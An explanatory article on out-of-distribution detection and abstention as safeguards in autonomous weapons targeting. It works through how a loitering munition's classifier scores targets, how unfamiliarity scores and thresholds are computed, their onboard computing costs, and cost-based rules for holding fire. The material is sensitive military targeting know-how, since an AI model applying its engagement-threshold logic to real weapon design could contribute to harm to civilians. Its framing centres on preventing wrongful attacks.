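# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as safeguards for autonomous targeting

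## What the safeguard is and what it would have to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of determining whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the data the model was trained on. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will label a picture of a teapot as one or the other, because it has no other label to give. An added OOD detector should flag the teapot before anyone relies on that label. In response to such a flag, a weapon would abstain, meaning it would withhold its attack because the object is unfamiliar or its identification is uncertain.

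Autonomous weapons have no agreed definition. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull writes that they are commonly understood as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, however, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

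The argument for the safeguard is that developers cannot test a weapon under every condition it will meet. War zones are harsh, changeable and full of opponents who want the sensors to fail, so the data a weapon collects there will differ from the data its developers used. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, concludes that some of the resulting failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A rule against a particular mistake ("never attack a bus") works only if somebody has thought of that mistake. An OOD check needs only a record of what is familiar, and in principle it makes the weapon hold fire in response to anything else.

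### One decision, step by step

Trumbull's Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that is useful for following a single decision. The aircraft circles over a chosen area for a set period, and when it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, it dives into the vehicle and explodes.

A sensor, such as a video camera, heat camera or radar, produces an image of the ground, which automatic target recognition (ATR) software then processes. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) describes two stages. A fairly simple detection stage proposes regions that might contain a target, for instance because something there is moving, and a classification stage assigns each region to a category. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on three categories: tank, armoured personnel carrier and truck. For one region, it outputs the probabilities 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest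 probability is the confidence. If the developers set the threshold for attacking a tank at 0.90, the region passes and the weapon dives to attack.

If a combine harvester appears, the three probabilities must still add up to one. The classifier therefore divides the total among three wrong answers, and the probability for "tank" could reach 0.90 or more. The design assumes that only objects from the categories the classifier was taught will appear.

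An OOD check would run between detection and attack, in addition to the confidence threshold. It would take the image region that the classifier examined, or the classifier's internal description of that region, and compute an OOD score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The weapon would attack only if the OOD score was low and the confidence was high.

Engineers can build the gate as a filter or a wrapper, to use the terms in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). A filter is part of the classifier and uses its features. This saves computing power, which is scarce on a small aircraft, but it makes the check depend on the quality of the classifier. If the classifier has learned features that do not distinguish harvesters from tanks, the filter uses those same features. A wrapper is a separate algorithm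 around the classifier. Its check is more independent, but it adds a second algorithm to run and test.

Either way, the check examines only what the detection stage passes on. If that is a tight crop around a vehicle, the check has no information about the people standing beside the vehicle.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of inputs the model learned from and how often each kind appeared. Frequency matters because the model may learn nothing useful about a vehicle that appears in only six of a hundred thousand training images.

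There is often no clear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Out of Distribution Detection*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), considers the simplest definition, that an input is OOD if it had zero probability of appearing in the training data. This definition rarely works because common statistical models, such as the normal distribution, give every value a nonzero probability. Developers therefore have to choose how improbable an input must be to count as OOD, and SEI concedes that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

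One of the two main ways inputs can depart from the training distribution is covariate shift, in which known kinds of object appear under new conditions. SEI gives the example of a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert and begins to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones in snowy mountains. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same, so a tank in snow is still labeled a tank. The shift can also occur because a lens blurs, a mounting works loose and vibrates, or a commander uses the weapon in a region it wasn't designed for. Viewing angle matters too. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a press report, describes a target-recognition algorithm that turned out to be right about a quarter of the time. In it, Missy Cummings,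 a researcher and former Navy aviator, traces such brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point.

Semantic shift occurs when an object belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, so every label the classifier can assign is wrong. Examples are the combine harvester, an ambulance of unusual build, and a school bus if the training set contained no buses.

The weapon's response should depend on the kind of shift. Under semantic shift, the classifier has no correct label to give, and holding fire is the obvious response. Covariate shift is harder to handle because the classifier may still be right about the tank in the snow, and a weapon that abstained at every change of weather would be of little use. But ignoring covariate shift is not safe either, since the desert system in SEI's example failed on exactly this kind of change. Ideally, a check would react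 to new conditions in proportion to how much they reduce the classifier's accuracy, which requires much more than detecting that the image has changed.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish a system's operational design domain, the conditions under which its engineers claim it is safe, from the model, which only approximates that domain. The OOD check therefore has to catch two kinds of case. In the first, the system leaves the domain, as when a weapon approved for deserts is flown over snow. In the second, the system is within the domain but meets something missing from the model, such as a rare armoured recovery vehicle in the desert. A careful commander could prevent only the first kind by consulting a map.

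### Three troubles that share the name "uncertainty"

Writers on autonomous weapons use "uncertainty" for several things that call for different remedies.

One kind of uncertainty is ambiguity, which comes from a poor view of a known object. For example, a tank may be half hidden behind a wall, or dust may reduce it to a smudge of forty pixels. The training data cover tanks well, but the image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether this is one. A view from another side may settle it.

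Unfamiliarity is different because it can occur even when the view is perfect. The harvester is close, well lit and in sharp focus, but the classifier has no category for it, so taking more images does not help.

The remaining problem is that an object's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. Under the law of armed conflict, some objects are military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use. Trumbull's examples are bridges and mobile-phone towers, which may cease to be lawful targets once the enemy stops using them. A weapon that strikes hours or days after launch may arrive after the change. Hodge and colleagues call this statistical pattern concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. A check that works on the image alone cannot detect it, because the image does not show who is using the tower. If the tower looks the same, the check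 computes the same score. Trumbull's tank that drives from an open field into a town raises a related problem. It remains a military objective, but the number of civilians the explosion would kill has changed.

An OOD check directly addresses only unfamiliarity. It may catch some ambiguous views by accident, since a heavily blurred image can also be unlike the training data. But if the developers trained on blurred images, as they often should, blur is in-distribution and should not trigger the check. Ambiguity is better handled with a calibrated confidence score, meaning one that matches how often the classifier is correct. Changed status requires fresh intelligence, or a limit on how long the weapon may operate and how far it may travel.

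A classifier can also misidentify objects like those it was trained on. Trumbull imagines a weapon that, in tests, mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If the training set had no buses, this is semantic shift and an OOD check is a sensible remedy. But if it had thousands, buses are in-distribution and should get a low OOD score, even when the classifier mistakes them for armoured vehicles. Hodge and colleagues note that developers can tailor a wrapper to catch familiar inputs that lead to wrong answers, but this is a different task from recognising novelty, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

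### What a weapon can do instead of attacking

Flagging an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) protects people only if a safe action follows. For robots in general, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) names two responses to an OOD input, switching to a fail-safe mode and handing over to a human operator. A flying munition has somewhat more options, but each depends on something that may be unavailable.

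- It can keep searching. This needs fuel, and it needs a record of what the weapon has already refused. Without the record the same bus comes up for judgement on every circuit. If the one-in-ten error applied afresh to each look, five looks would give a 41 percent chance of at least one wrong acceptance. (Real errors on the same object tend to repeat, so the true figure would probably be lower.)
- It can refer the case to an operator. This needs a working radio link, an image good enough for a person to judge, and time to judge it before the target moves or the fuel runs out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, points to the awkward fact that militaries want autonomy partly for places where communications fail, and in those places the human fail-safe is absent.
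- It can break off an attack that has already begun. This needs a check that goes on running during the dive, when the image improves by the second, and enough height and speed to pull out. Below some altitude the option is gone.
- It can disarm itself, or destroy itself in the air. Disarming needs a fuze that reliably becomes safe, and even then a heavy object comes down somewhere. Self-destruction needs a place where the blast and fragments hurt nobody, and choosing that place is another judgement about an unfamiliar scene.

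The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains a version of this idea. It says a weapon must terminate an engagement or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that the original text mentioned only time, and that the new one adds geography and leaves room for other constraints. Limits on time and place are easy to check, because a clock and a satellite receiver can show when the weapon has exceeded them. No comparable instrument exists for unfamiliar objects, so the OOD check would have to fill that role. If it misses the harvester, even the best fallback will not be triggered.

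### The two errors

A check of this kind can wrongly accept an object or wrongly refuse one. If it accepts the harvester as familiar, nothing stops the weapon from acting on the wrong label and attacking it. If it refuses an ordinary enemy tank, the tank drives on, perhaps towards the troops the weapon was protecting, and the weapon may be wasted. Over time, commanders who lose many good targets to false alarms also have a reason to loosen the threshold or switch the check off.

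Both errors differ from a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that may not lawfully be attacked. An unfamiliar object can be a lawful target, such as a new model of enemy tank, and a civilian truck is unlawful to attack however familiar its type.

For any given score, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The example code in DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, the documentation of a software library for examining datasets, takes a typical approach. It computes scores for the reference data and sets the threshold at their 95th percentile. The check will then refuse about one familiar input in twenty, as long as conditions in the field match the reference data. Developers can therefore choose the rate of false refusals in advance, but choosing the rate of false acceptances this way would take a representative sample of the unfamiliar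 objects the weapon will meet, and nobody has one. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write numerical targets for both rates into the requirements for a detector, which is surely right. But a false acceptance rate measured in a test applies to the unfamiliar objects in that test, and it may not hold for the different ones the weapon will meet.

Error rates also have to be read alongside the number of objects the weapon will encounter. Trumbull's weapon recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 10 percent of school buses for them, so a fleet of these weapons that encounters 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses attacks about ten of each. His remedy, flying at night and keeping the weapon at least 500 feet from schools, seems a good one, but it works because testing had revealed the confusion with buses. OOD detection is for confusions that testing has not revealed, where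 a commander does not know which places to avoid. SEI describes it as a last line of defence, behind rigorous testing and monitors for known failures, and thinks it likely that no method will catch every unreliable prediction.

How far a force can rely on this last line of defence is mostly an empirical question. Do OOD scores separate the unfamiliar from the familiar when the two look alike, as a bus and a troop carrier may from above? Does the separation survive snow, a new sensor, or an enemy who has arranged the scene to defeat it? How many lawful targets would a force have to give up to bring wrongful engagements down to a stated rate? Have weapons already in service broken off when they should have, and do people make better judgments when a machine warns them? The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual on developmental testing, warns that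 AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Most OOD checks are themselves AI components, which raises the question of what evidence could show that a check works in a scenario nobody tested. There is also the legal and moral question of how low the error rate must be before a weapon may choose its own targets, if any rate is low enough.

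## How unfamiliarity is scored, and why plain confidence fails

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If fₖ is the logit for class k, the probability of that class is

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the classes. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The exponential makes it positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

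Suppose the classifier for tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks outputs the logits (6, 1, 0) for one region of an image. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the probability of "tank" is 99.1 percent. For another region the logits are (4, −1, −2). Each is two lower than before, so the evidence for every class is weaker. The exponentials are now 54.6, 0.37 and 0.14, but the probability of "tank" is still 99.1 percent. Subtracting the same amount from every logit divides each exponential and their sum by the same factor, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them.

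The level of the logits can carry useful information. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two real images. A classifier trained on ten classes of small photographs, such as ships and frogs, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a photograph from those classes and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of them. A score that keeps the level of the logits was 11.19 for the first image and 7.11 for the second.

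The exponential also turns a modest lead in score into high confidence. If one class leads each of two others by five, its confidence is 98.7 percent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 percent on random noise. But a randomly chosen real digit got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. So a confidence of 91 percent means little as a probability of being right, but comparing it with the values that familiar images usually get can help detect unfamiliar ones.

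### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network can become more confident as inputs become less like the training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

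The proof takes an image and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the scaled image cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie exactly for the fastest rate, the gap between one logit and the rest keeps growing, and the confidence tends to 100 percent. For instance, if the logits in that last region are 3α, 2α and α, the confidence is 66.5 percent at α = 1, 99.3 percent at α = 5 and 99.995 percent at α = 10.

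Engineers often soften overconfident outputs by dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature. For these inputs, that only delays the rise in confidence, because the gaps between logits keep growing. A score that keeps the overall level of the logits also fails if the largest logit is rising, because the input then looks more familiar the farther it is from the training data. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works only on the classifier's output can identify these inputs.

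Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the pixels of an image have a maximum value. They therefore scaled images of random noise and searched for the smallest α that gave 99.9 percent confidence. The median was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a classifier of the ten-class photographs. Many of the scaled images had pixels outside the permitted range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, over 98 percent of the images still got more than 95 percent confidence from normally trained networks. So the problem also occurs among valid images, but these were artificial, and the experiment cannot show how often a real harvester or bus would cause it. The proof also covers only piecewise linear networks, which excludes transformers, a newer design that many image classifiers now use.

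Some classifiers avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and fade to zero with distance. Far from all the training examples, the logits become equal, and a three-class classifier gives each class a probability of about 33 percent. They could not find a similar guarantee for modern networks and called finding one a very important open problem.

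### Scores that use the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest OOD score, which uses the maximum softmax probability. To make it rise with unfamiliarity, one can write it as

score(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Using plain confidence to detect unfamiliar objects assumes that the classifier will give such objects similar scores for several classes. This fails when the object shares a strong feature with one class and little with the others, as a tracked harvester might with a tank. The weapon described earlier also already requires a confidence of 0.90 before it attacks, so an OOD check based on the same number would only repeat or raise that requirement.

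The energy score of Liu and colleagues restores the level that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

For the logits (6, 1, 0) the energy is −6.01, and for (4, −1, −2) it is −4.01. Higher energy means less familiar, so the second region looks more suspicious even though its confidence is the same. (Many papers report the energy with its sign reversed, which is why the house-number pair above had positive scores.) In practice the energy is close to minus the largest logit. Liu and colleagues show how it relates to confidence:

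log(maxₖ pₖ) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ

A familiar image tends to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

There is a theoretical argument for energy as well. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats exp(fₖ(x)) as proportional to the probability of meeting input x together with label k. Adding up over the labels gives

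−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

where Z is a constant that is the same for every input. Ranking images by energy would then be the same as ranking them by how improbable they are, which is just what an OOD check needs.

The energy score depends on the logits describing how common different inputs are, and ordinary training doesn't require that. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. If a network added ten to all three logits whenever a harvester appeared, its loss on tanks, carriers and trucks would be the same, and the harvester would get a very low energy. Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that training tends to push energy down for the training images. That seems right as a tendency, but no part of the loss pushes energy up for other inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests these methods on photographs of plant disease, found energy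 better than maximum softmax, but cautions that energy may separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly in a network trained without unfamiliar examples.

### Distance from the training images

A network first reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, then computes the logits, a shorter list, from them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, used a radar-image classifier with 256 features. Two images with quite different features can produce the same three logits, so a score based on features can use information that the logits lack.

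Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose. Developers run the training images through the network and compute the average feature vector μₖ for each class. They then compute one covariance matrix S, which describes how far features typically spread around their class average in each direction, and which all the classes share. For a new image with features z, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

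score(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix S⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 9 and 1. An image that is 3 away from the tank average in the first feature scores 3²/9 = 1, while one that is 3 away in the second scores 3²/1 = 9 and is much more suspicious.

The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that the clouds all have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if features are distributed this way, the correct class probabilities take the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well with features that are not Gaussian, so a working classifier doesn't show that the assumption holds. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow such a distribution.

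*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the assumption that features form Gaussian clouds and found it badly wrong for several strong networks. The length of the feature vector varied much more than Gaussian clouds would allow, both within and between classes. In one such network, images with short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether they were familiar or not. This explains why the Mahalanobis method often accepts plain black or single-colour images. Such images contain little variation, so they activate the network weakly and produce short vectors. A frame filled with smoke or taken through a dirty lens could plausibly do the same.

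Müller and Hein's remedy is to first divide each feature vector by its own length. They tested this on 44 networks and found consistent improvement. It makes the assumption that all class clouds have the same shape less wrong, but still not true. On their measure of how much the clouds differ in shape, one poorly fitting network went from 0.26 to 0.12, while a network that had suited the method from the start scored 0.05 with or without the change. They also describe an earlier variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images. It is meant for unfamiliar objects that closely resemble familiar ones, where most of the ordinary distance may come from properties unrelated to class.

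Lee and colleagues also altered each image slightly to make it look more familiar, which better separated familiar and unfamiliar images, and combined scores from many layers of the network. Together, these two additions raised the share of house-number images their detector caught in one test from 54.5 to 96.4 percent. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) continues work on the second idea. Both additions require a lot of computing, and the weights for the layers came from a separate set of validation examples.

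Nearest-neighbour distance avoids assuming any shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) introduced the modern version, and Rainey and colleagues applied it to radar images. Developers compute the features of a reference set of familiar images, scale every feature vector to length one and store them all. In the field, the check does the same to the new image, finds its k-th closest stored vector, and uses the distance as the score:

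score(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual image in the reference set can make a strange object look familiar. A larger k protects against this, but a rare, legitimate kind of tank may then score as unfamiliar if the set has only a few pictures of it.

Both distances assume that unfamiliar objects fall far from familiar ones in feature space, but training doesn't ensure that they do. The network learned features that separate tanks from carriers and trucks. A harvester's big rotating reel doesn't help separate those classes, so the network may not represent it at all, and the harvester may fall among the tanks. A harmless change in imaging conditions can also move a tank far from familiar examples. Rainey and colleagues found that their check flagged many radar images that the classifier labelled correctly.

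### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task, starting from different random settings. The idea is that the training data force the networks to agree on familiar inputs, and that elsewhere they are free to differ. With M networks, the ensemble's probability for class k is the average

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

and a common measure of disagreement is the entropy (a measure of spread) of this average, minus the average entropy of the individual outputs:

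score(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Suppose one network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Their average is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and their disagreement is 0.63. If both had output (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. No score based on one set of probabilities can separate unfamiliarity from ambiguity. Disagreement can in principle, because it is high when an unfamiliar object leads the networks to give confident but different outputs, and low when a poor view fits two known classes equally well and every network gives those classes equal probability.

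Bayesian methods follow the same reasoning. Instead of one setting of the network's weights w, they use a probability distribution over settings that fit the training data D:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it by averaging over sampled settings. Monte Carlo dropout does this with little computation by running one network many times and switching off random units on each run.

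An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar object because nothing forces its networks to disagree about it. The networks usually share training images and an architecture, so they may all learn that tracks and a boxy body mean "tank", and then all call a harvester a tank. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, write that Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles give better-calibrated confidence but generally deal with inputs from the training distribution, and are not sufficient for inputs that differ a lot from it. Hein and colleagues express a similar view, citing an earlier study of disease detection from images.

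### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

All the methods so far leave the network to treat unfamiliar inputs however it happens to. Developers can instead train it on a set of sample outliers, images that belong to none of its classes, and add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × outlier loss

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Hein and colleagues used blurred random noise as outliers and penalised high confidence on it. Outlier Exposure, a method from the same period, uses large collections of real photographs. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to energy with two margins, a and b:

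outlier loss = average of max(0, E(x_in) − a)² + average of max(0, b − E(x_out))²

The first term penalises familiar images whose energy is above a, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below b. With a = −6 and b = −4, a tank with an energy of −5 adds a penalty of 1, and a harvester with an energy of −6 adds a penalty of 4. Training therefore pushes the energies of the two groups apart. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* sets the margins a and b from the energies the already trained network gives to familiar and unfamiliar validation images, so developers need another set of unfamiliar examples.

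This approach depends on the sample outliers resembling the inputs the system will later receive, so its benefit can be narrow. In tests by Hein and colleagues, training on noise cut a ten-class photograph classifier's average confidence on noise from 82.5 percent to 10 percent, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs from a related collection with a hundred other classes, average confidence barely changed, from 76.4 to 76.1 percent. Noise that the researchers had adjusted to raise the classifier's confidence also fooled it easily, until they included such noise in training. Scaling an input up far enough still made even the version trained on adjusted noise confident, as the theorem predicts.

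For a weapon, the obvious outliers are buses, tractors, ambulances and harvesters. Training on them is worthwhile, but it covers only the mistakes somebody has already thought of.

A learned reject class uses the same outliers differently. Developers add a further output for "none of these" and train it like any other class. With K real classes its probability is

p_reject = exp(f_reject) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) + exp(f_reject))

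and the weapon abstains when this is high. If the real logits are (6, 1, 0) and the reject logit is 8, the reject probability is 88 percent. If the reject logit is only 3, it is less than 5 percent. The network produces a high reject logit for things that resemble its examples of "none of these", and that is a strange class to learn, since it has to cover everything in the world except three kinds of vehicle. Something unlike both the vehicles and the outliers can fall on either side. The ReLU theorem applies to this network too: far from the training data one class still wins with near certainty, and it may be "reject" or "tank".

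### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Developers train it only on familiar images. The OOD score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

score(x) = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖²

This method assumes that the autoencoder will be bad at reconstructing inputs unlike those it was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a form of it in 2016 and found that it beat maximum softmax on some tasks but not all. An autoencoder can serve as a wrapper, so the harvester's reel could raise the reconstruction error even if it doesn't affect the classifier's output.

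The assumption breaks down when the autoencoder learns to rebuild edges, curves and patches in general, because it can then also rebuild new objects made of the same parts. DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* shows this on a small scale. It trains several detectors on the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and tests them on 8 and 9. An 8 is a fair example of a new object made from familiar strokes. A plain autoencoder caught 27.4 percent of the unseen digits. A variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the code, caught 4.8 percent while refusing 6.1 percent of familiar digits, so it was no better than refusing at random. These were small networks with only three passes through the training data, and larger ones trained for longer would probably do better.

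Pohland and Tomlin combine reconstruction error with softmax for a ground robot. They start from the inequality

P(correct) ≥ P(correct | familiar) × P(familiar)

and take the first factor from the classifier's confidence and the second from the reconstruction error, compared with the errors typical of each class. The product is low if either factor is low. They also have a version that works on parts of an image, which hides one segment at a time, has a network fill in the gap, and measures how wrong the filling is. In a simulated lunar landscape this marked the astronauts and equipment that were missing from the training images. The robot could respond by reversing and turning away, which a munition in a dive cannot do. Still, a map of unfamiliar regions could be useful to a weapon whose detector has cropped out the people standing next to a vehicle, provided the check gets the whole scene.

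A more direct approach would be to train a generative model to estimate the probability p(x) of each image, then refuse the improbable ones. Hein et al. and Liu et al. both decided against this, citing earlier work in which such models gave high probability to images from outside their training data.

### Setting the threshold

For any of these scores, developers can set the threshold using only familiar images, after choosing the share α of them that they are willing to refuse. Rainey and colleagues sorted the scores of n familiar images from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position (1 − α)n. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 images, that is the 9,900th score. On a separate set of similar images, the check refused between 1.0 and 1.7 percent, close to the intended 1 percent.

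In the energy example, suppose the developers accept a 5 percent refusal rate on familiar images, and 950 of 1,000 such images have an energy of −5 or less. The threshold is then −5. The region with an energy of −6.01 passes, and the weapon abstains on the region with −4.01, even though the classifier is 99.1 percent confident about both.

The threshold should be set using images the network did not train on, because networks usually fit their training images better than new ones, and a threshold from those images would be too strict. This may be why DataEval's autoencoder, whose threshold came from training scores, refused 7.3 percent of new images of familiar digits when the intended rate was 5 percent. Using more images also tends to bring the true refusal rate closer to the target. With 10,000 independent images and α = 0.01, it will typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of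 the target. With 200 images, only two lie above the threshold, and the typical error is about 0.7 points. Many frames from one video of one tank give far less precision than the same number of independent images.

Scoring a target repeatedly creates more chances for false refusals as well as false acceptances. If a weapon scores 300 frames during an approach and abstains when any score exceeds the threshold, a 1 percent false refusal rate per frame would give it a 95 percent chance of refusing an ordinary tank, assuming errors in different frames were independent. An error rate measured on single images therefore doesn't carry over directly to a whole engagement.

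None of this controls how many unfamiliar objects a detector accepts. In DataEval's tutorial, the best of these detectors used nearest neighbours and accepted 95.2 percent of familiar digits, almost exactly as designed, but it also accepted 63.0 percent of the unseen digits. (The tutorial's printed output indicates that the detector searched the eight class logits instead of the 64 features the tutorial describes, which may have hurt the result.) How to balance rejecting familiar objects against accepting unfamiliar ones, given the harm each does, is a separate mathematical problem.

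### What the checks cost on a small weapon

A small munition has limited battery power, memory and cooling, and it must finish each calculation before the scene changes. The table gives rough arithmetic for a three-class classifier with 256 features and four-byte numbers. For comparison, the ResNet-20 that Rainey and colleagues trained, a small network, needs about 160 million multiplications to classify one 64-by-64-pixel radar image.

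| Method | Extra memory | Extra computing per image region |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | None |
| Energy | None | A few operations |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 0.27 megabytes | About 200,000 multiplications |
| Mahalanobis distance with the additions of Lee and colleagues | Averages and a covariance matrix for every layer used | A gradient calculation and another run of the network for every layer used |
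| Nearest neighbours, 10,000 stored images | About 10 megabytes | About 2.6 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours, 1 million stored images | About 1 gigabyte | About 256 million multiplications |
| Ensemble of five networks | Four more networks | Four more runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 runs | None | Up to 19 more runs |
| Training on sample outliers, with energy as the score | None | A few operations |
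| Reject class | About 1 kilobyte | 256 multiplications |
| Autoencoder | A second network | One run of that network |

Most of these scoring methods add little computation. The basic Mahalanobis distance adds about 0.1 percent to the classifier's work, and a search through 10,000 stored images adds less than 2 percent. A search through a million images takes more computation than the classification itself. Developers can store fewer images, but the check then has fewer examples of what is familiar, and rare vehicles are the most likely to be left out.

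Methods that run whole networks repeatedly are harder to fit. If a processor can classify 20 frames a second with one network, an ensemble of five cuts that to four unless the designers add hardware. At 50 metres per second, the weapon then travels 12.5 metres between classifications instead of 2.5. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra memory but not the extra time. Designers could reserve the slower check for regions that have already passed the confidence threshold, since the weapon would not attack the others anyway. That helps a lot during a search over open country, but less in the final seconds, when every frame shows a candidate target.

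Training on outliers and adding a reject class require almost no extra computation in flight, but developers must first collect outlier images and train on them, and they have to repeat this work whenever they update the classifier. The distance methods need less rework after an update, but new weights produce new features, so developers still have to recompute the stored averages, reference vectors and thresholds.

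## The mathematics of withholding fire

Whatever score a weapon uses, it needs a rule for when to hold fire. Take a single object, and let p be the probability that it is a valid target. A right engagement brings a benefit B, a wrongful one does harm C, and abstaining counts as zero. The expected value of attacking is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, then C = 99B and the weapon should attack only when p is above 0.99. With C = 9B the threshold is 0.90, and with C = 999B it is 0.999. Because abstaining counts as zero, B has to include any harm the tank would do if the weapon abstained. C is an input to the formula, and how large it should be is a moral question. If the weapon can wait for a better view, and waiting is worth V, the threshold rises to (C + V)/(B + C).

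Chow (1957) used this kind of reasoning to design a character-recognition machine, assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. He assumed that the designer knows the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that reads one typeface, but nobody has the equivalent statistics for everything a weapon might fly over.

The rule doesn't require an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2. The classifier then answers whenever one class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, a weapon only has to determine whether p is above or below 0.99 for a given object.

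### When the probability is wrong

With C = 99B, an error of one percentage point in p changes the calculated expected value of an attack by B, the value of a valid target. If the weapon computes 0.995 for an object whose true probability is 0.90, it calculates an expected gain of 0.5B when the true expected value is a loss of 9B.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, a partial remedy that helps with errors somebody has measured. For example, if tests showed that buses are usually labelled as troop carriers, developers could require more confidence for "troop carrier" than for "tank".

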